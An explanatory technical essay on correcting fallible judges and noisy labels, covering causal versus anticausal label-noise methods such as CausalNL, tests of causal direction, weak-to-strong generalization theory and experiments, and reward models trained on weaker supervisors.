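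With labels for a few questions, a careful learner could do more than choose between them. It could notice that the misleading policy's most common answer is always one too high, and subtract one to get the right answer to all the remaining questions. Outputs from a policy that is reliably wrong would then be as informative as those from a competent one. The predicted loss in the table applies only to a judge that assumes the most common answer is right. The invented subject would therefore also test whether judges use their labels to learn how a policy's answers relate to the truth, or just assume that common answers are good.

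## What the answer means for correcting a fallible judge

We can't work out how often a judge errs from its verdicts alone, as we saw in the earlier example of a judge that passes 70% of answers. Asking the judge about the same output many times doesn't solve this problem. If the judge approves output x 70% of the time, x may be good and the judge wrongly rejects it 30% of the time, or x may be bad and the judge wrongly approves it 70% of the time. On the causal view, a complete input determines whether x is good or bad, but we still can't tell which from the verdicts.

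### When repeated verdicts are enough

A judge that is better than chance on every output would approve each good output more than half the time and each bad one less than half the time. An output with a 70% approval rate would therefore have to be good. With enough verdicts on each output, we could recover every clean label, whether the task is causal or anticausal.

With a partial input, even this condition isn't enough. Suppose the judge always approves x if it is good and approves it 49% of the time if it is bad. If it approves x 70% of the time overall, x has only a 41% chance of being good, since 0.41 + 0.59 × 0.49 ≈ 0.70. This can't happen if the judge errs equally often on good and bad outputs.

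A judge with good average accuracy can still be worse than chance on some outputs. For example, it may be right about 90% of proofs yet approve one persuasive but faulty proof 70% of the time. Collecting more verdicts on that proof only makes the mistake look more certain.

Some judges are fixed rules or models that always give the same item the same label. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Hunter Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) studies labels of this kind. Such a judge's probability of error on each item is either 0 or 1, so it can be better than chance on every item only if it never makes a mistake.

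Researchers have tried weaker assumptions, such as an upper limit on error rates, or errors that depend only on certain parts of an item. Yao and colleagues object that such assumptions are hard to confirm from noisy data alone. Lin, Yao and Liu write in *Learning the Latent Causal Structure for Modeling Label Noise* that noisy data reveal the error rates only for some "special" items, so a method must then relate those rates to the rates for all other items. That second step looks risky for AI outputs, because how often a judge approves programs that crash immediately is a poor guide to how often it approves programs that fail once a month.

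### A method that assumes the label came first

Another approach is to make assumptions about the items instead of the judge. CausalNL, a method Yao and colleagues proposed in a 2021 paper, assumes that the clean label helped cause the item. Their example uses street photographs of house numbers. The house's number determines what is on the plate, and the plate, together with hidden features such as lighting and viewpoint, determines the photograph. An annotator then records a number from the photograph, sometimes the wrong one.

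With Z for the hidden features, the joint distribution is

P(X, Ỹ, Y, Z) = P(Y) P(Z) P(X | Y, Z) P(Ỹ | Y, X)

Only the photograph X and the annotator's label Ỹ are observable, so CausalNL trains four neural networks to fill in the rest:

1. One network guesses the clean label from the photograph.
2. Another guesses the hidden features from the photograph and the guessed label.
3. A third rebuilds the photograph from the guessed label and features.
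4. A fourth predicts the annotator's label from the rebuilt photograph and the guessed clean label.

Training reduces the errors in steps 3 and 4 together. In most of the experiments, the hidden features are only 25 numbers, too few to describe a whole photograph, so the guessed label must carry some of the information needed to rebuild the photograph. This pushes the method towards labels that match real groups of photographs.

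Yao and colleagues demonstrate the idea on points that form two interlocking crescents, one for each class, with 45% of the labels wrong. They limit the hidden features to a single number, so the points of each class must lie along a curve. CausalNL recovers the two crescents, while two standard methods that don't make this assumption fail.

As in the earlier example with two clusters of pen strokes, the shape of the data can't show which label belongs to which crescent. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this and use a technique called co-teaching to name the groups. Two copies of the model train side by side, and each learns from the examples whose labels the other fits most easily, on the assumption that those labels are probably correct. This should work for the crescents if the errors are spread fairly evenly, since 55% of the labels are still right. If most of the labels in one crescent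 were wrong, the method could give that crescent the wrong name.

The benefit was largest when many labels were wrong:

| Images | Wrong labels | Accuracy of CausalNL | Best of the other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 20%, added artificially | 81.5% | 81.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50%, added artificially | 77.4% | 50.4% |
| House numbers | 50%, added artificially | 85.4% | 69.0% |
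| Clothing1M (clothes) | Real errors | 72.2% | 71.0% |

The gain on real errors was only 1.3 points before rounding, so the large gains may partly result from how the researchers generated the artificial errors. Yao and colleagues also leave to future work the proof that their assumptions make the error rates identifiable. In *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning under Structural Causal Models*, the published version of the same paper, they claim only that items "generally" contain information about their labels when the label is the cause. The qualification is needed because a label can cause an item without leaving a visible trace in it.

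*Rethinking the Value of Labels for Instance-Dependent Label Noise Learning* (Deng, Zhang and Zhang, 2023) keeps the assumption that the clean label comes first, but splits the hidden features into "content" features, which the label affects, and "style" features, which it does not. Both can affect the annotator's verdict. This split suits AI judges, whose verdicts often depend on style, but the paper's main example is again a writer who decides on a digit before writing it.

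### What goes wrong if quality is an effect

If quality is an effect of the output, CausalNL is weakest at step 3, where it rebuilds the item from its label. We can still calculate P(X|Y) for correct proofs, but this distribution doesn't describe how proofs are produced, so we have no reason to expect correct proofs to form one simple group and incorrect proofs another. The groups a learner finds may reflect something other than correctness.

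Suppose a policy writes half of its proofs by induction and half by contradiction, and that 80% of the induction proofs and 40% of the contradiction proofs are correct. Within each group, the judge is right on 75% of the correct proofs and 75% of the incorrect ones, so it approves 65% of the induction proofs and 45% of the contradiction proofs. A learner that gave every proof in a group the judge's majority verdict would call all the induction proofs correct and all the contradiction proofs incorrect. It would be right on 80% of the first group and 60% of the second, so the attempted correction would reduce overall accuracy from the judge's 75% to 70%.

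Grouping outputs by something closer to quality can help, even when causation runs from output to quality. Suppose 25 outputs give the same final answer to an arithmetic question, so they all have the same clean label, and the judge assesses each one separately with 60% accuracy. If its errors are independent, the majority verdict is right about 85% of the time. But if the judge has a misconception about the answer, its errors aren't independent and pooling the verdicts won't help.

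### Separating what determines quality from what misleads the judge

In *Learning Causal Transition Matrix for Instance-dependent Label Noise*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2024) use a graph that suits the causal view better. They divide each item into a part that determines its clean label and a part that affects how likely the annotator is to err. For a proof, these might be the argument and the layout.

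They want to know how the verdict would change if someone could set the clean label while leaving the item alone, which they write as P(Ỹ | do(Y), X). For a proof, nobody can do that, since correctness can't change unless the argument does. But they prove that under their graph

P(Ỹ | do(Y), X) = P(Ỹ | Y, X₂)

where X₂ is the part that affects the judge's errors. The right-hand side only requires comparing correct and incorrect proofs with the same kind of layout, which is possible.

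Suppose a developer has reliable labels for a few hundred proofs and finds that the judge approves 95% of correct proofs whatever the layout, 60% of incorrect proofs with a tidy layout, and 10% of incorrect proofs with an untidy one. If half of the tidy proofs and half of the untidy proofs are correct, a tidy proof that the judge approves has a 61% chance of being correct, and an untidy one has a 90% chance. The developer can therefore trust the judge's approval more when a proof is untidy, without assuming anything about how proofs cluster.

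This calculation needs true labels for some proofs. Li and colleagues don't have any for training, so they use co-teaching to select labels that are probably right and treat those as true. If a judge is most confident when a tidy layout has misled it, this selection would count many faulty proofs as correct, and the developer would underestimate how often this happens.

Separating the two parts may also be hard. Under the graph, the argument can affect the verdict only by making the proof correct or incorrect, or through features that belong to X₂. But subtle errors are harder to spot than obvious ones, so the same feature of the argument can make the proof wrong and make the judge less likely to notice. A method could count subtlety as part of X₂, but it would have to find an error before it could measure how subtle the error is.

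### Can noisy data reveal the direction?

If the choice of method depends on the causal direction, it would help to have a test for it. Yao and colleagues proposed one in their 2023 paper on noisy labels. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Robust Method to Discover Causal or Anticausal Relation*, describe a version that uses only the items and their noisy labels:

1. Sort the items into clusters without looking at the labels, with as many clusters as there are labels.
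2. Match each cluster with a label so that as few items as possible disagree with their cluster.
3. Flip more and more of the observed labels at random, and measure the disagreement each time.
4. If the disagreement changes, conclude that the label causes the item. If it stays the same, conclude that the item causes the label.

With two labels, clusters that carry no information about the labels disagree with half of them, and flipping labels at random doesn't change that. If the clusters disagree with only 10% of the labels, flipping a random fifth of all the labels raises the disagreement to 26%.

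The flipping rate also has to vary between items. Suppose every label in one region disagrees with its cluster and every label in an equally large region agrees. The average disagreement is 50%, which looks like chance. Flipping 40% of the labels in the first region and 20% in the second lowers the average to 40%, which no longer looks like chance.

Yao and colleagues report that the test identified the direction accurately on a variety of datasets. But it measures whether clusters of items predict the observed labels, which isn't the same as causal direction. If the clerk stamps images with strokes longer than 3 mm, and stroke lengths cluster around 2 mm and 6 mm, the clusters disagree with only about 8% of the stamps. Flipping a fifth of the stamps would raise this to about 25%, and the test would indicate that stamps cause strokes. The test depends on the assumption that when items cause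 labels, the boundary between labels is unrelated to the gaps between clusters, but a boundary can fall near a gap by chance.

For AI outputs, a further difficulty is that Yao and colleagues' test uses the noisy label in place of the clean one, on the grounds that an annotator's verdicts must have some relation to the truth. If a policy writes either very short or very long answers, and the judge favours long ones, the clusters will predict the judge's verdicts well but might not predict which answers are correct. And if the policy was trained on the judge's verdicts, the test could detect the judge's own standard in the outputs. To find out whether the outputs can help correct the judge, a developer would have to run step 3 on reliable labels.

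### How a student can correct its supervisor

Hunter Lang and colleagues offer a different explanation of how a learner can become more accurate than its labels. Their explanation relies on similar items having the same label. They study a weak supervisor, meaning a judge less capable than the model that learns from it. In their theory, the true label is a function of the item, as the causal view holds for proofs, and so is the supervisor's label.

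Each item has a neighbourhood, a set of items that count as similar to it, such as all its paraphrases. A student is robust on an item if it gives the item and all its neighbours the same label. Expansion measures how well neighbourhoods connect the items that the supervisor labelled correctly to the ones it got wrong. If expansion is high, any large group of correctly labelled items has neighbours among a large share of the wrongly labelled ones.

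Suppose ten answers give the same correct solution in different words. The judge accepts eight but rejects two because they begin with an apology. A student that recognises all ten as paraphrases has to give them the same label. It will disagree with the judge twice if it accepts them all and eight times if it rejects them all. If it is trained to match the judge as closely as possible, it will therefore accept all ten, which corrects both of the judge's mistakes.

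Now suppose the judge rejects the two answers because they use a method it doesn't understand. It also rejects their paraphrases, which use the same method. The eight accepted answers use a different method and aren't neighbours of the rejected two. The student can then match the judge perfectly by learning its mistake.

For items with the same true label, Hunter Lang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions,

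student's error ≤ d + α(1 − 1.5c) + 2αn/(1 − 2α)

- d is how often the student disagrees with the supervisor.
- α is how often the supervisor is wrong, which must be less than half the time.
- c measures expansion from correctly labelled to wrongly labelled items.
- n is the share of items on which the student isn't robust.

In the example with the apologies, d and α are both 20%, n is zero and c is close to 1. The bound is therefore about 10%, half the judge's error rate, although the student makes no mistakes. If c were zero, the bound would be 40%, which covers the case where the student copies all the judge's mistakes and adds as many of its own.

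The researchers tested the theory on film reviews. Their supervisor was a crude rule that calls a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", and negative if it appears less often. The student was a simple classifier that used a pretrained model's numerical representations of the reviews.

| True label | Supervisor's error | Measured expansion | Bound on student's error | Student's error |
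|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 0.85 | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 33% | 0.50 | 37% | 35% |

The bounds come from a tighter version of the formula, and the errors are the worst of five training runs. In line with the measured expansion, the student corrected most of the supervisor's mistakes on negative reviews but made no net correction on positive ones. It also labelled reviews the rule didn't apply to, none of which it had trained on, with errors of 16% for negative reviews and 29% for positive ones. Measuring expansion still requires true labels to identify which items the supervisor got wrong.

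### Does this need an anticausal structure?

The proof requires a student that treats neighbours alike, but it doesn't require the label to cause the item. The student will do badly if neighbours often have different true labels, which depends on what counts as a neighbour. For example, when the items are mathematical proofs, changing 2(m + n + 1) to 2(m + n) + 1 barely changes a proof's text but makes it wrong. A student that represents proofs by their wording would put the two versions close together, while a student that follows the algebra could tell them apart and still recognise the same proof in different words.

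This kind of correction doesn't conflict with the 2012 rule either. The rule concerns outputs without labels, but here every output has a verdict, and each verdict carries some information about the standard of quality. The assumption that paraphrases deserve the same label lets the student apply verdicts on some outputs to others. This is an assumption about the standard, so someone who thinks the output distribution carries no information about quality can still accept it.

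Other theories also emphasize how the student represents its inputs. In *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Xue and colleagues relate a student's remaining errors to what it can learn from its representations but the supervisor can't learn from its own. From this they derive a measure that needs no labels and that predicted performance trends across 52 language models on five language tasks. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyses a strong reward model that learns from a weak one's scores. It models the inputs as a mixture of tasks, not of good and bad outputs, and nearly all the inputs belong to the task of interest.

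### Weak supervisors for reward models

The experiments that made this approach well known date from 2023. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a small language model on true labels, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels. They then measured how much of the possible improvement the larger model achieved:

gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (student trained on true labels − supervisor)

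If a supervisor is right 60% of the time, a student trained on its labels 61%, and the same student trained on true labels 70%, then training on the supervisor's labels has recovered 10% of the gap between the supervisor and the student trained on true labels. Students typically recovered about that much on the comparison data used to train ChatGPT's reward models, and almost never more than 20%. On 22 standard language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half.

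Students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, which means they copied some of the supervisors' mistakes. On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues countered this by also rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions, including those that contradicted the supervisor's labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method works only if the student's confident disagreements are usually right.

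Burns and colleagues suspected that reward modelling went badly because pretrained models have no prominent concept of which response people prefer. So they first trained the students to predict the text of the ChatGPT conversations, good and bad, without the human ratings. This raised the share of the gap recovered by roughly 10–20%, even though the model that set the upper limit got the same extra training. The unrated conversations so made students better at learning from a fallible supervisor. As with GRAM, the reward model that first learned to write responses, the benefit could come from information about quality in the outputs or from practice with that kind of text.

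Training a model on flawed labels can also make the true labels easier to predict from its internal activity. Burns and colleagues trained simple probes on a student's internal activity with true labels. The probes were 72% accurate before the student trained on weak labels and 78% accurate afterwards, compared with 82% for a student itself trained on true labels. Training a model on a fallible judge's verdicts and then training a probe on it with a small set of reliable labels may therefore work better than either step alone.

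They also checked whether students just remember answers from their pretraining text. They trained a simple classifier on the representations of an image model that had learned from unlabelled images, using labels from an older, weaker model. This recovered about 40–60% of the gap, so a representation learned entirely from unlabelled inputs can help correct a supervisor. But image labels such as "dog" plausibly describe what caused the image, and under the 2012 rule, unlabelled inputs should help in that case.

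### When the preferences come from another dataset

A student model that corrects its supervisor on one dataset may not do so on another. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models with 8 billion parameters on the verdicts of models with 1 to 2 billion, then tested the reward models on preference datasets with different prompts, writing styles and annotators.

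They suspected that training on weak labels damages useful representations that the student already has. Their method, Representation Anchoring, keeps a frozen copy of the original student and penalises the new one for moving away from it:

loss = disagreement with the supervisor + λ × distance from the original representations

The distance is the average squared difference between the two models' internal activity while they read a response, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This table shows how many percentage points more accurate than its supervisor a Llama student was after training on the dataset HelpSteer3:

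| Test data | Ordinary training | Representation Anchoring |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 1.7 | 3.6 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 1.5 | 8.2 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.8 | 7.9 |

The method didn't always help. A Qwen student trained on the same dataset was 2.6 points less accurate than its supervisor on Anthropic Helpful, whereas with ordinary training the two were about equally accurate. The datasets differ in several ways, and Le and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that damaged representations are the only cause of poor transfer.

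The reported percentages of the gap recovered are hard to interpret. For Qwen on Anthropic Helpful, the supervisor was only about a quarter of a point less accurate than the student trained on the original labels, so an improvement of 2.75 points counts as recovering more than 1,000% of the gap.

On an unfamiliar dataset, ordinary students trained on weak labels were on average 6.4 points less accurate than students trained on that dataset's own labels. Students trained on the original preference labels also lost 5.2 of those points, which came from the change of dataset. Only the other 1.2 came from the weak supervision, and Representation Anchoring reduced this to 0.2. In these experiments, collecting preferences from the right kind of prompt would have helped more than replacing the weak supervisor.

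The "true" labels in both sets of reward-model experiments are verdicts from people or other models. A student that learns to predict them perfectly will also have learned the raters' shared mistakes, and those mistakes would count as successes in these tests. The tests show how well a student can recover a better judge's verdicts from a worse judge's, but the better judge's verdicts may also be wrong.

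Developers with a small budget for reliable labels should spend some of it on outputs where the judge and the student it trained agree. If the judge mislabels a whole group of similar outputs, the student learns the mistake too, so the two don't disagree. Suppose they disagree about 150 of 1,000 outputs and are both wrong about 60 of the other 850. A reliable check of 100 of those 850, chosen at random, would find about seven errors, and a developer could then look for what the mislabelled outputs have in common.
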